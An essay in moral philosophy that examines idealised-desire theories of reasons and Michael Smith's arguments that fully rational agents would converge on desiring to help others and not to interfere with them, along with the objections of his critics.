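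Perhaps one procedure is right whatever the person thinks of it. Carlsmith finds full information the most plausible candidate, because someone who knew everything would have nothing more to learn from the world. But if we can't work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, as Hume held, we can't work it out from all of them either. A fully informed person would still have to settle his conflicting desires. He might balance general principles against his judgements about cases, but he would have to decide how much weight to give simplicity. Scientists may favour simple theories because these are more often true, but a subjectivist can't appeal to an independent truth about value to justify the same preference. If we instead imagine many copies of the person debating and voting, somebody still has to choose the voting rules.

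The person's actual attitudes might instead determine the procedure. This fits subjectivism, and Williams once justified correction similarly, by claiming that any rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed. But some people would rather be deceived, and others are as undecided about how to reflect as they are about everything else. Carlsmith also objects that this would make a person's views about procedure infallible, although we revise such views. If someone learned that his favourite way of reflecting would make him stop caring about his friends, he might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

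Coherent extrapolated volition is another theory of idealised preferences. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it as a goal for a very powerful AI, which would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Insofar as the theory relies on who people wish they were, it faces the same difficulty, because people may have conflicting wishes about who to be, or wishes they would give up on reflection.

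The remaining option is to let the *idealised* person choose the procedure. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. Almost any procedure could pass a test that requires only that the idealised person approve of the procedure that produced him. If we brainwashed a man into caring only about paperclips, we could also make him believe that the treatment had shown him what really matters. We also can't avoid the circle by choosing a definite stopping point. If a person's values are what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, we can ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years.

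Objectivists also have to use their present methods of reasoning to decide which methods to trust. But they can say that some method is in fact better at discovering what matters, even if nobody can prove which one. Subjectivists have a harder problem, because on their view there is nothing to discover until something has determined the procedure.

### Too little correction and too much

A subjectivist faces a dilemma about how much to correct. If the correction removes only mistakes about means, people's final desires stay the same and the theory fails, because Caligula would only become more efficient at getting what he already wants. If the correction is heavy enough to change final desires, it may produce someone so different that it is no longer obvious why the actual person should care what this new person wants.

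Carlsmith illustrates the second danger with an idealised version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons no human could understand. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. The being tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he went through the same procedure, but he would also agree after a successful brainwashing. An objectivist could say that the being might have discovered something valuable, whereas for the subjectivist the patterns are valuable to Carlsmith only because the being wants them. We wouldn't let a vastly enlarged version of a dog decide whether to put the dog down, and Carlsmith asks what makes our case different.

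Railton's adviser helps a little. This idealized version of the person considers what to want for his actual self, so it need not impose its own tastes on him. But idealization may also have changed what the adviser thinks is good for him, or how much it cares about him.

A moderate correction might avoid both dangers, and Sobel's justification suggests stopping once the person knows what the option is like. This works well for pineapple, since he can learn what he needs to know from one bite, which barely changes him. It works less well for a choice between lives, because he may have to become a different sort of person to know what a life of nursing or of faith is like, and that is where Nora's two counterparts disagreed.

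### Steps, votes and trustees

A reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed making the correction in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next one. This would at least prevent anyone from changing drastically all at once. But even if every step is approved, the first person might not approve of the last. A man might be happy to become slightly less attached to his friends, and so might each later version of him, until the last has no friends and doesn't mind. The original man might have refused to begin if he had seen where the steps led.

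Horne's *Too many cooks* (*Synthese*, 2022) accepts that one person can have many ideal selves and looks for a way to choose between them. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness and good relationships, and cares intensely about the environment. Her ideal selves, all fully informed and coherent, might include a marine biologist, a banker who invests in green technology and a terrorist who blows up power stations.

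We might give priority to the ideal self closest to the actual Greenie. Horne replies that closeness is hard to measure, because we could count the desires that survive, or weigh them by their strength or by how long she has had them. It is also unclear why closeness should matter. We idealised Greenie because she may be badly wrong, so we can't assume that the best correction is the one that changes her least.

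The ideal selves could also vote. Under one system, the Borda count, each voter ranks $n$ options and gives $n-1$ points to the first, $n-2$ to the second, and so on. Extreme options might lose because few of the selves rank them highly. Horne suspects that some voting system could overcome the technical problems, but objects that the actual Greenie could rarely work out the result. Even if she did, it might not move her, because the selves who supported the winning option could have had incompatible reasons. Deciding who gets a vote is also a problem. Nora's two experiences can come in two orders, which produces a tie. A third would allow six orders, so the result could depend on how finely the theorist divides up what she has to learn.

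Horne's own solution is to let the actual person choose. If Greenie were aware of all her possible ideal selves, she would choose to be one of them, and she should do what that self would tell her to do. Like a trustee, the chosen self looks after her interests but doesn't take instructions from her. One might object that the actual Greenie is the wrong person to choose, since idealisation was needed because she is ignorant and confused. Horne answers that all the candidates are already ideal, so she can't choose an irrational one, and that choosing for herself makes the result less alien to her.

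This is a fair answer, but it doesn't remove the problem of order. Greenie would have to get to know every ideal self before choosing, and her preference might depend on whether she met the terrorist or the biologist first. Horne admits that if this choice had no determinate result, the original problem would remain. The proposal also doesn't protect anyone from Greenie, since Horne allows that she might recognise the terrorist, with a rush of excitement, as the person she had always wanted to be.

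Carlsmith gives up the idea that any ideal self has authority over him. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith responds that the friend can reject that self, even if every procedure leads to it. We can treat our ideal selves as advisers and trust them less as they become harder to understand, but in the end we each have to create our values by choosing. This avoids the dilemma because no procedure determines what a person has reason to want. But it also leaves no standard by which the choice could be mistaken, and Carlsmith says he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one.

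He also considers a less drastic response, tolerating some indeterminacy. Some men are bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Similarly, a person's plausible ideal selves may disagree about a great deal and still all reject a life spent eating bricks. We could then say that something is definitely good for the person if all of these selves want it, and that there is no fact of the matter where they disagree. This might settle many questions for most people. But a subjectivist would still have to say which ideal selves are plausible, since some procedure will make almost anyone want to eat bricks. And Caligula's ideal selves, if they all start from his love of suffering, may all favor torture.

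## Whether fully rational agents would come to want the same things

If Caligula's ideal selves all favour torture, then any theory that bases people's reasons on their own ideal selves implies that he has reason to torture. Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) avoids this by requiring ideal selves to agree. As Smith now restates the proposal, something is desirable only if every possible agent whose desires are immune to reasoned criticism would want it for its own sake. An agent is open to reasoned criticism if, for example, he is ignorant of the means to his ends or his desires don't cohere. If $D^*_a$ is the set of final desires that agent $a$'s ideal counterpart has, then:

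$$x \text{ is desirable} \iff x \in D^*_a \text{ for every possible agent } a$$

Something isn't desirable if even one ideal agent doesn't want it. Caligula's love of suffering therefore gives him no reason to torture, as long as one ideal agent doesn't share it. But if Caligula is also an ideal agent and doesn't want suffering relieved, then relieving it isn't desirable either.

Smith adopted this demanding condition to solve what he called the moral problem. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, sets out the claims that seem to conflict: moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts; anyone who judges an act right is motivated to do it, unless he suffers from some practical irrationality such as weakness of will; and beliefs can't motivate anyone without a separate desire. Smith's solution was that judging an act right is, roughly,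 believing that we would all want to do it if we were fully rational. A rational person who has this belief will also have a matching desire.

Without the word "all", two people who disagreed about torture might both be right, because each would be describing his own ideal self. Sobel replies that Humeans can still disagree about whether Caligula has a reason to torture, and one of them will be wrong about what Caligula would want. That seems correct, but their dispute is then about Caligula's psychology, and Smith wanted moral facts that hold for everyone.

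### Why actual agreement is not enough

Smith imagines that everyone who actually exists finally desires only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Making their desires more coherent would change nothing, so all their ideal counterparts would agree. But this agreement would be accidental, because in another possible world everyone might want only something else, such as knowledge, and the moral facts there would be different. Pleasure is desirable if we apply the formula to actual people alone, but nothing is desirable if we also include the people in the other world. Sobel remarks that if agreement among actual people were enough, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters.

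Something about reasoned criticism must therefore *explain* why all possible agents would agree. Smith grants that generality, coherence and unity can't explain it. More information can't either if it only tells people how to get what they already want.

His explanation in 1994 relied on beliefs about what is desirable. Suppose two people both believe that they would want to help strangers if their desires were fully informed and coherent. One of them wants to help strangers and the other doesn't. As Strandberg reports, Smith argued that the second person's psychology is less coherent, even if the belief is false, because he lacks a desire that he thinks he would have at his best. This suggests how argument could bring people's desires together:

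1. People argue about what is desirable, and give up beliefs that the arguments don't support.
2. Coherence requires their final desires to match their new beliefs.
3. As they become better informed and better at reasoning, their beliefs converge.
4. At the limit, ideal reasoners have the same beliefs about what is desirable, and therefore the same final desires.

This is a clever response to Hume. Although argument can't show that a desire is false, it can show that a belief about what is desirable is false, and coherence then gives the agent a reason to change the desire. Step 3 is the weak point, since Caligula could also be coherent by believing that suffering is desirable.

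These beliefs are also partly circular. To believe that something is desirable is to believe that ideal reasoners would all want it, but ideal reasoners want it partly because they believe it is desirable. A group of friends would have a similar problem if each wanted to eat wherever the whole group would agree to eat. If none of them had any other grounds for choosing a restaurant, there would be no fact for them to discover about where they would agree to eat.

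### Smith's evidence for agreement

Smith thought the record of moral argument supported step 3. *The Moral Problem* gives three reasons for optimism, which *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* quotes. People already agree about a good deal. Moral argument has helped to resolve some past disagreements that looked as entrenched as today's. And where a dispute now seems hopeless, we can often explain why without suggesting that fully rational people would share it.

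Sobel accepts that people have come to agree about some moral matters, but doubts that reason produced most of this agreement. Many successful moral arguments have contained errors of fact and logic. Their audiences were often in no position to object, or already shared the speaker's upbringing and moral vocabulary. Smith needs cases in which radically different cultures came to agree *because* of good arguments. Like Parfit, he also hoped that ethics would make progress as religious belief declined. But if it does, past moral agreement gives his view less support, since much of it depended on religious authority.

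### Tastes and ideals

Ideal agents surely needn't all like the same drinks. Smith prefers beer to wine but doesn't think wine drinkers are irrational. To allow for such differences, as Sobel explains, Smith treated a person's preferences as part of his circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would want himself to go to the wine bar. He and the wine drinker then agree about what to want in each other's circumstances, although they order different drinks.

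This doesn't work for every preference. Sobel borrows a contrast from Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it. By contrast, Gibbard wants not to be cruel even in situations where he would want to be. His preference about spinach is a taste, while his opposition to cruelty is an ideal. To agree completely, ideal agents would have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and share all their ideals. Full rationality would therefore have to settle even disagreements about personal ideals that have little to do with morality. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even in situations where they don't care about looking fashionable, while others think this should depend on what they feel like wearing.

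Sobel also thinks the requirement rules out reasons that people obviously have. If a woman deliberates perfectly and then learns that other ideal agents have ended up with different desires, then on his reading of the 1994 theory she has no reasons at all, not even to avoid pain. Smith could require agreement about one desire at a time, as the formula above does, so that a dispute about fashion wouldn't affect her reason to avoid pain. But that reason would still depend on whether every other possible ideal agent agreed about pain, and it is hard to believe that it does.

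Smith now says he was wrong to require agreement about non-moral reasons, because it is up to each of us to decide how to live, based on whatever desires we happen to have. He still requires agreement about moral reasons. This change accounts for people's different tastes in beer and fashion, but not for their disagreements about cruelty.

### Moral Twin Earth and the Daleks

Smith names Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons among the critics of convergence. In 1992 they used a thought experiment about a planet called Moral Twin Earth to argue against naturalism in ethics, which treats moral properties as natural ones. *moral twin earth* (2011) outlines the thought experiment. Suppose that "right" refers to whichever property of actions causally regulates our praise and blame, and that for us this is maximising happiness. The people on Moral Twin Earth are very like us, but a different property,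 say respecting rights, regulates their praise and blame. When they call an act right and we call it wrong, we seem to disagree with them, not just to use the word differently.

The example also raises a problem for convergence. Even if everyone on both planets corrected their factual errors and made their desires coherent, it is hard to see why the two groups would come to want the same things, since each can justify its principles by appeal to other things it believes and wants. If their desires still differ, Smith has to say either that one group has reasoned badly or that neither group's goal is desirable.

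Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, considers creatures much less like us, the Daleks of the television series *Doctor Who*, who care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone who isn't a Dalek. Lenman describes them as brilliant logicians who pursue these ends with great ingenuity. He argues that rationalists, who think that moral requirements are requirements of reason, face a dilemma. If rationality requires little more than consistency, the Daleks are fully rational and have no reason to adopt our view. If it requires more, we can call them irrational, but only because we have built some of our morality into our definition of "rational".

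Smith argued that rationality must require more. If one person says that an act is right and another says that it isn't, at least one of them has a false belief, and we expect fully rational people not to have false beliefs. So when we disagree with the Daleks about extermination, we already assume that full rationality would end the disagreement.

Lenman thinks this moves too quickly from disagreement to a failure of reason. People can disagree about whether a gallery should buy a Turner or a Pollock without expecting all rational people to eventually choose the same painting. A rationalist could insist that moral claims are true in a stronger sense than claims about which painting to buy, so that anyone who denies a true moral claim has made a mistake that reason could correct. But he would have to argue for this, because our disagreement with Daleks doesn't establish it.

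Smith also feared that we couldn't take our moral commitments seriously if reason didn't require them. Lenman compares these commitments with Romeo's love for Juliet. Reason doesn't require Romeo to love her, and he would hardly love her less if someone pointed this out, so people can be serious about a desire that reason doesn't require. But unlike Romeo, who doesn't think everyone else should love Juliet, we apply our moral commitments to others when we think the Daleks should stop exterminating people.

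Lenman's most troubling point is that reasoning might lead us to agree with the Daleks. If all agents would reach the same final desires wherever they started, some agents' desires must change a great deal, and ours might be among them. Lenman says that if ideal reasoners all came to favour extermination, we would conclude "so much the worse" for the requirements of reason. One could reply that we should look for an error in their reasoning instead, just as we would look for the error in a proof that $2 + 2 = 5$ without doubting that arithmetic is a matter of reason. But on Smith's theory, what is desirable is what ideal reasoners would all want, so once we grant that they are ideal, we can't say that they have made an error.

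Smith replied in *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons* (1999) that Lenman's criticisms missed their target and that Lenman's anti-rationalism was implausible. But even if moral requirements must be requirements of reason, it doesn't follow that any exist. Smith still had to show that ideal reasoners would want the same things.

### Shinger and Shcanlon

By 2024, Smith had concluded that his argument that fully rational agents would come to want the same things was circular. He credits the objection to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who raised it in 2010. Ideal reasoners were supposed to reach agreement by bringing their principles and judgements into reflective equilibrium, but the results are only as credible as the judgements the reasoners start with. Philosophers call this the "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection. In *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, Ellis and McBrayer (2019)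 phrase it as the complaint that the method gives no principled reason to rely on some inputs instead of others.

Smith illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent at reasoning. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and wants the greatest total well-being. Shcanlon becomes a contractualist and thinks, roughly, that we should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject. Each has studied the other's premises and rejected them on grounds that satisfy him.

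Suppose Shcanlon and Shinger discuss whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Shcanlon is sure that this would be wrong and treats his certainty as evidence against utilitarianism. Shinger feels the same reluctance, but he explains it as a habit that is useful in ordinary life and misleading here. Each position is coherent, and more facts about the case won't settle their disagreement.

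If Shinger and Shcanlon are both ideal reasoners, then ideal reasoners don't converge. To save convergence, we need to show that at least one of them started from premises that weren't credible. The obvious test is whether someone's premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable. But the theory defines these terms in a circle:

- What is desirable is what all ideal reasoners would want.
- Ideal reasoners are those who reason well from credible premises.
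- Credible premises are those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable.

Smith saw the difficulty in 1994 and tried to rule out bad reasoners as guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't define either without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. If Shinger dismisses a premise that nearly everyone accepts, he might be arrogant or the only one who has escaped group-think.

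Harman's example of a successful criminal raises a similar problem. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith doesn't answer the example adequately, and that his condition for rightness is "deceptively strong" because it requires unanimity. A criminal could listen carefully to everyone who condemned him, re-examine his premises and still want to steal. It would be hard to call him arrogant except because he reached the wrong conclusion.

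In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue that the objection to reflective equilibrium exaggerates the importance of where people start. They think the method doesn't need a strong filter on its inputs, because people can assess doubtful commitments as they go along, and that critics overlook how holistic and social the process is. This may well be a good defence of the method as a way for people to justify their beliefs. But Smith needed the method to bring every possible reasoner to the same result, and Shinger and Shcanlon still differ after assessing their commitments and listening to each other.

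Smith therefore calls his 1994 attempt to vindicate morality a failure. He adds that if morality requires that ideal reasoners converge and nobody can show that they would, one might even infer, as Joyce does, that moral claims are systematically false. McGrath instead defends believing in moral facts without expecting agreement about them. Shinger might then be right even if no argument could convince Shcanlon. Smith rejects this because he thinks moral facts have to enable people to get along by freely doing what they have reason to do, and facts that even ideal reasoners couldn't discover would be useless for that. He now hopes to derive a narrower agreement from the nature of agency.

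### Disagreement among philosophers

Real philosophers are also divided about the theories that separate Shinger from Shcanlon. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. One question was about consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, deontology, which holds that some acts can be wrong even if they have the best results, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for the 1741 philosophers whose answers counted:

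| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.05% | 19.70% |
| Consequentialism | 30.56% | 21.42% |
| Virtue ethics | 36.99% | 25.04% |

The first column includes philosophers who chose more than one theory. Another 33.83 per cent of responses fell under "other".

Respondents to the PhilPapers survey agreed somewhat more about particular cases. To save five people, 63 per cent would turn a trolley towards one person, and 13 per cent would not. Only 22 per cent would push a man off a bridge to save five, and 56 per cent would not.

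These figures are evidence against the idea that training in moral argument has already produced agreement about moral theory, but they are very weak evidence about ideal reasoners. The respondents had limited time and information, and many may have kept the theory they learned from their teachers. We also can't tell from a survey whether more argument would settle a dispute. And the questions were about theories, not final desires, so a deontologist and a consequentialist who gave opposite answers might still want mostly the same things. Even unanimous answers wouldn't have established convergence, because the philosophers might have been like the people in Smith's world of pleasure-lovers, who all agree but could just as coherently have wanted something else.

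## Deriving desires from what an agent is

The pleasure-lovers in Smith's example agree only by accident. In 1994, Smith argued that good reasoners would come to agree. He has abandoned that argument, and in work published since 2011 he has tried to derive a necessary agreement from what an agent is.

Deriving desires from what an agent is looks promising because agency seems ethically neutral. A torturer is as much an agent as a nurse. If being a good agent nevertheless required some concern for other people, the torturer's ideal counterpart would have that concern whatever the torturer wanted, and philosophers would not have to stipulate it. Smith calls such an argument the "holy grail of moral philosophy", because it would show that anyone who responded rationally to their circumstances would choose to act morally.

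### From one's own beliefs to other people

Thomson calls kinds that have their own standard of success "goodness-fixing kinds". A good tennis player reliably wins, and we can know this without a view on whether tennis is worth playing. To find the standard for agents, Smith uses an account of action that he traces to Hume. On this account, a bodily movement is an action if a final desire and a belief about how to realise it together cause the movement in the right way. Smith therefore measures agents by how well they know the world and realise their final desires in it.

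A follower of Hume can accept all of this. Smith's 2013 argument is that the Humean picture of an ideal agent still breaks down, and that only certain desires can repair it:

1. An ideal agent fully has and uses the capacities to know the world and to realise her final desires, and would do so across a wide range of possible circumstances.
2. On the Humean view, an ideal agent can have any final desire, including a desire to believe some proposition *p*.
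3. To realise that desire in all these circumstances, she must believe *p* whether or not it is true. To know the world in all of them, she must be sensitive to whether *p* is true. She can't do both.
4. An ideal agent's mind is as coherent as possible, so if some further mental state would remove the conflict, having that state is part of being ideal.
5. A dominant final desire not to interfere with her own present capacity to know would remove it.
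6. Being ideal now includes being ready to be ideal later. So she also wants not to interfere with her later capacities, and wants to do what she can to make sure that she will have them.
7. It would be arbitrary to limit these desires to herself.
8. So every ideal agent wants to help all agents to have these capacities, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

Suppose a woman's son is missing and she wants, for its own sake, to believe that he is alive. If he is dead, she can have that belief or know what has happened to him, but not both. Most people have no desire like this, but their ideal counterparts don't avoid the conflict, because an ideal agent's capacities have to hold up in circumstances where her desires are different, and the Humean can't rule out any desire in advance.

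The Humean could drop one of the two capacities from the standard. Smith replies that someone who couldn't realise her desires would hardly be an ideal agent, and that someone who didn't know the world would have no reliable way of realising them. A better Humean reply is to assess agents separately for knowledge and for getting what they want, and accept that doing better on one may mean doing worse on the other. Smith thinks we should settle for such a divided ideal only if we can't find a more unified one.

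He finds one by adding the dominant desire in step 5. If the woman's son is dead, she will come to know it. She won't get her wish to believe otherwise, but she will still be doing what she most wants to do, so her two capacities no longer conflict.

Smith infers that the missing state is a desire because he can't think of anything else that would work as well. Even if the woman's beliefs were immune to her desires, she could still stop reading the news or pay a hypnotist, and it is hard to see what would prevent her except a contrary desire. This part of the argument seems fairly strong.

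Step 6 extends the desire to the future. Somebody who plans to deceive himself next year seems no better an agent than somebody who deceives himself today. Smith also imagines a person who wants something to be true later, even if he no longer wants it by then, and who arranges things now so that he can't act on a change of mind. For example, a young man who wants to be a sailor all his life might burn his school certificates so that he can't become a doctor if he ever wants to. Someone who doesn't care whether he will be able to act on his desires at all is also less than ideal, for a similar reason.

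Smith's argument gets most of its moral content from the step from the future self to other people. He argues that an agent directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She can affect her later ones, but also other people's, and he finds no deep difference between the two cases. Parfit gave a similar argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against people who care about their own futures but not about anyone else.

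If all the steps work, the ideal counterpart's final desires have two parts:

$$D^* = M \cup D'$$

$M$ contains the desires to help and not to interfere, and $D'$ contains the counterpart's other final desires, which vary from person to person. $M$ is the same for everyone, so it satisfies independence. To get from $M$ to reasons, Smith adds that something is good relative to a person if that person's ideal counterpart finally desires it, and that whatever supports the claim that something is good is also a reason to want it. Everyone therefore has a reason to help and not to interfere.

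This would supply reasons in several cases that subjectivists found difficult. A baby is an agent because it already has desires and simple beliefs, so the torturer has a categorical reason to leave it alone. The coherent anorexic has a reason to eat, because starving would destroy her capacities. Parfit's man has a reason to avoid agony on a Tuesday, because nobody in agony can think or act properly. The grass-counter can go on counting, as long as he helps people when he should.

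Smith also derives more familiar duties. A young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema but stays home because he doesn't feel like going. He has interfered with her knowledge, since he led her to believe he would be there, and with her desires, since she could have spent the evening doing something else she wanted. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless and that only a powerful man can help her get ahead has failed to help her develop the capacities of an agent. The theory can explain what is wrong in both cases with one pair of desires, which is a strength.

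### The argument from robustness

Smith's 2024 article makes less of the conflict within a single mind and compares whole theories of normative reasons. He assumes that everyone can agree on a bare concept of an ideal agent, as someone who robustly has and uses the capacity to do what he has normative reason to do. Different theories of reasons then give different conceptions of this agent, and Smith compares them in two ways:

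- Parsimony: a theory is better if it explains at least as much as its rival with less.
- Robustness: a theory is better if its ideal agents would go on using their capacities, and doing what they have reason to do, in more of the situations where something has gone slightly wrong.

Smith applies these tests to a Humean theory that already includes self-control. To show that self-control need not be mysterious, he imagines a man who pinches himself whenever he is about to act against his own judgement, and the pain brings him back to his senses. Self-control makes the Humean's ideal agent better able to resist temptation, but his present desires may still conflict with his later ones or with other people's.

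The Humean can stipulate harmony with other people as well as harmony over time. In the ideal case, the people around the agent have desires that fit with his, or he is powerful enough to dominate them, or he is causally isolated from them. Smith replies that such an agent is merely lucky. In a slightly different case, where the harmony fails or he loses his power, other people may stop him from doing what he has most reason to do.

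Smith's ideal agent has the desires to help and not to interfere, and would be open to criticism without them. If he loses his desire not to interfere with his later self, he can recognise this as a failing and use his self-control to leave his later self alone anyway. The Humean's agent can't correct himself in this way, because on the Humean view losing the desire isn't a failing.

By the same reasoning, Smith concludes that an agent can be ideal only among other ideal agents. However well someone manages their own life, other people may deceive them or destroy what they have made. People also depend on others in childhood to develop their capacities. Smith's 2025 version bases the conclusion on two vulnerabilities, to one's earlier self and to other people. He also argues that the Humean view contradicts itself, because it allows an ideal agent to have any final desires at all but requires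 a robustness that only certain final desires can provide.

Smith concludes that his theory is more robust than the amended Humean theory and equally parsimonious, since neither needs anything beyond the natural world. But he leaves the argument that his conception is the best one "for another day". This is a large omission, because improving on one rival doesn't show that every ideal agent must have these desires. A theory that required people to care about their own future capacities, but not about other people's, would have much of the same advantage in robustness while requiring fewer desires. So Smith's claim of equal parsimony isn't obviously true, unless parsimony depends only on whether a theory goes beyond nature.

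A stranger and even more robust rival would be a man whose only final desire is that things be however they turn out to be. Nobody can frustrate him, and he needs no company. Smith can answer that this man is never disappointed only because he wants so little. On the 2025 definition, a person's capacity to realise desires is maximal only if it doesn't depend on what that person desires. This is a good answer, but it is in tension with the claim that ideal agents must have two particular desires. Smith would have to say that these two are different because they protect the capacity to realise all the rest.

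### Whether excellent agents have any authority

In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, Bukoski (2016) objects to several of these steps. In *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Lindeman sets out Bukoski's objections and answers some of them on Smith's behalf, although she isn't convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

One objection is that Smith uses "ideal agent" in two senses. In his older theory, people's reasons depend on what they would want if they were fully rational. In the newer argument, an ideal agent is an excellent example of the kind "agent", much as a toaster can be an excellent toaster. Even if all excellent agents want to help, it doesn't follow that fully rational people do, and so it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to help.

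Lindeman replies that the two ideals needn't coincide completely. Smith only has to show that a fully rational counterpart would have whatever desires an excellent agent must have. She argues for this by comparing desires with information. A person who lacks relevant information may still reach the right view about what is desirable, but only by luck, so full rationality requires the information. Someone with no desire to protect her own thinking might also be right only by luck, because another desire could have led her to deceive herself. Full rationality therefore requires the protective desire as well.

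This works well for the woman with the missing son, but less well for a desire that strangers be able to get what *they* want, since a person can usually think clearly even when strangers can't. Enoch's objection about the watch also applies to the reply. If the counterpart's desires make things desirable, it is unclear what she would be lucky to get right.

In *Constitutivism* (2020), Enoch argues that Smith's theory, despite its distinctive features, is still vulnerable to an objection he had raised against earlier constitutivists, that people need not care about being agents. Lindeman quotes an earlier manuscript of the chapter, in which Enoch asks why we should care about the function of agency. He isn't satisfied with the answer that this is simply what "reason" means, because he thinks a substantial question can't have a merely linguistic solution.

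Lindeman answers that Smith only has to explain why everyone has certain reasons, not make anyone care about them. She is right that people can have reasons they don't care about, just as there can be strong evidence against a belief that someone refuses to examine. But falling short as a burglar gives nobody a reason to practise picking locks, and Enoch asks why falling short as an agent should matter more.

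Smith's 2024 article offers a partial answer, adapted from Descartes. Suppose I want to find out whether I can know anything by reflection alone, so I attend to the question and discover that I exist. I have then acted on a desire, realised it, and learned something about the world. Anyone who asks whether he is an agent is therefore already an agent. So the standard for agents, unlike the standard for burglars, applies to everyone who could ask about it, but it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to meet it.

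### The missile and the future

Bukoski also questions whether good agents must preserve themselves as agents. His example, as Lindeman reports it, is that a good missile doesn't preserve itself indefinitely, because it has to blow itself up to do its job. If agents are different, Smith needs to explain why; otherwise he seems to have chosen his conception of agency because it helps him derive morality.

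Lindeman explains this with a distinction, taken from Kieran Setiya, between activities that can be completed and activities that can't. Telling a joke is complete at the punch line. Spending time with friends can stop but is never complete. A missile's guidance system has to last only until the missile hits its target, but an agent whose activity is never complete will always have a use for her capacities.

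Eating a peach seems to complete the realising of a desire, since a person who wanted the peach no longer wants it afterwards. Lindeman replies that final desires are mostly for things like looking after one's family, being a good neighbour, learning and staying healthy. People can keep realising these desires without the desires ending. This is true of many final desires, but Smith's standard has to apply whatever a person wants. A man might want only to finish a cathedral. Lindeman could say that realising desires in general is still unfinished after the man has realised his only one, but it is hard to see why the man should care about that.

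Self-sacrifice is a more serious difficulty. A mother who dies saving her child may get what she most wants, and it would be absurd to call her a defective agent. Lindeman allows for this in a note, saying that ceasing to exist isn't a way of becoming worse. That may explain why the mother isn't defective, but it weakens the case for a desire to preserve agents. If dying doesn't make someone a worse agent, killing a stranger painlessly doesn't make the stranger a worse agent either. Smith avoids this by including a desire that agents keep their capacities, but Lindeman's argument from unfinished activity was supposed to help explain such desires.

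### A powerful agent who needs nobody

Bukoski's objection to step 7 is that my future self is me and other people aren't. Smith must explain why this difference is irrelevant, and he can't do so by assuming that morality is impartial. Sobel thought the difference was relevant when he argued that a person's reasons come from their own future concerns but not from other people's.

Lindeman thinks Smith doesn't need to claim that my relationship to other people is generally like my relationship to myself at other times. She relies instead on two specific similarities. First, I can influence other people's capacities and my own later ones, but I can't directly exercise either now. Second, I depend on both other people and my past self for what they provide and for not interfering with me. For example, if I stop a girl from studying medicine, I may one day need the doctor she would have become.

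Lindeman argues that a final desire to help everyone protects an ideal agent better than caring about his own capacities and helping others only as a means to protecting them. Even a fully informed agent wouldn't know facts about the future, so he couldn't be sure whose help he would need, and he might come to depend on anyone. An ideal agent must also have everything he might need to remain ideal, however unlikely he is to need it.

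But a Caligula could be so powerful that nobody can harm him and he needs nobody's help. He could also know the world very well and nearly always get what he wants. He would then look like a superb agent by the standard of knowing the world and realising one's desires in it.

Smith answers that Caligula might easily have been weaker, and that his success depends on his power. This would be persuasive about the historical emperor, whose own guards killed him. It is less persuasive about a Caligula whose power is secure, because Smith's test concerns only situations slightly different from the ideal one. Lindeman's stronger requirement applies even to a secure Caligula, since he could possibly need a doctor one day. But it is also possible that any given person will one day overthrow him. If every possibility counts, he has grounds for helping everyone and also for locking everyone up. Lindeman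 notices part of this problem in a note, where she says that helping someone may enable that person to harm the helper, and that Smith must explain why this doesn't count against his view.

We could try to settle the matter by comparing probabilities. Suppose Caligula lives among 100 people, each of whom has a 99 per cent chance of never interfering with him, and that a single act of interference would ruin him. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody interferes is

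$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If he could lock them all up with a 90 per cent chance of lasting success, he would be much safer doing so. Each of them would have to be about 99.9 per cent reliable for trusting them to be as safe as imprisoning them. These numbers are invented and leave out the help that free people could give him, but they show that respecting others isn't always the more robust choice. Whether it is depends on how dangerous other people are and how much the agent needs them.

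Smith's later versions avoid this calculation by surrounding ideal agents with other ideal agents. Caligula would have no reason to fear such people, because they would all want not to interfere with him. Even if one of them lost that desire, self-control would restrain her. But Caligula would then be safe because of *their* desires. If he were the only person in the community who cared nothing for the others, they would still leave him alone, and he could cheat them whenever it suited him. He might need to keep them healthy enough to go on respecting him, but that would give him only an instrumental desire for their welfare.

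Smith could reply that Caligula's neighbours are not ideal if they have someone like him to fear. Caligula would then lack ideal company, so by definition he wouldn't be ideal either. This treats his neighbours' vulnerability as a defect in him. The original idea of a good agent, as one who knows the world and gets what he wants in it, doesn't seem to justify that. In other goodness-fixing kinds, the weakness of others doesn't make a member defective. If a perfect tennis player wins all his games, two perfect players can't play each other, and each would do best against weak opponents. Smith gives parasites as an example of a goodness-fixing kind, and a good parasite flourishes at its host's expense.

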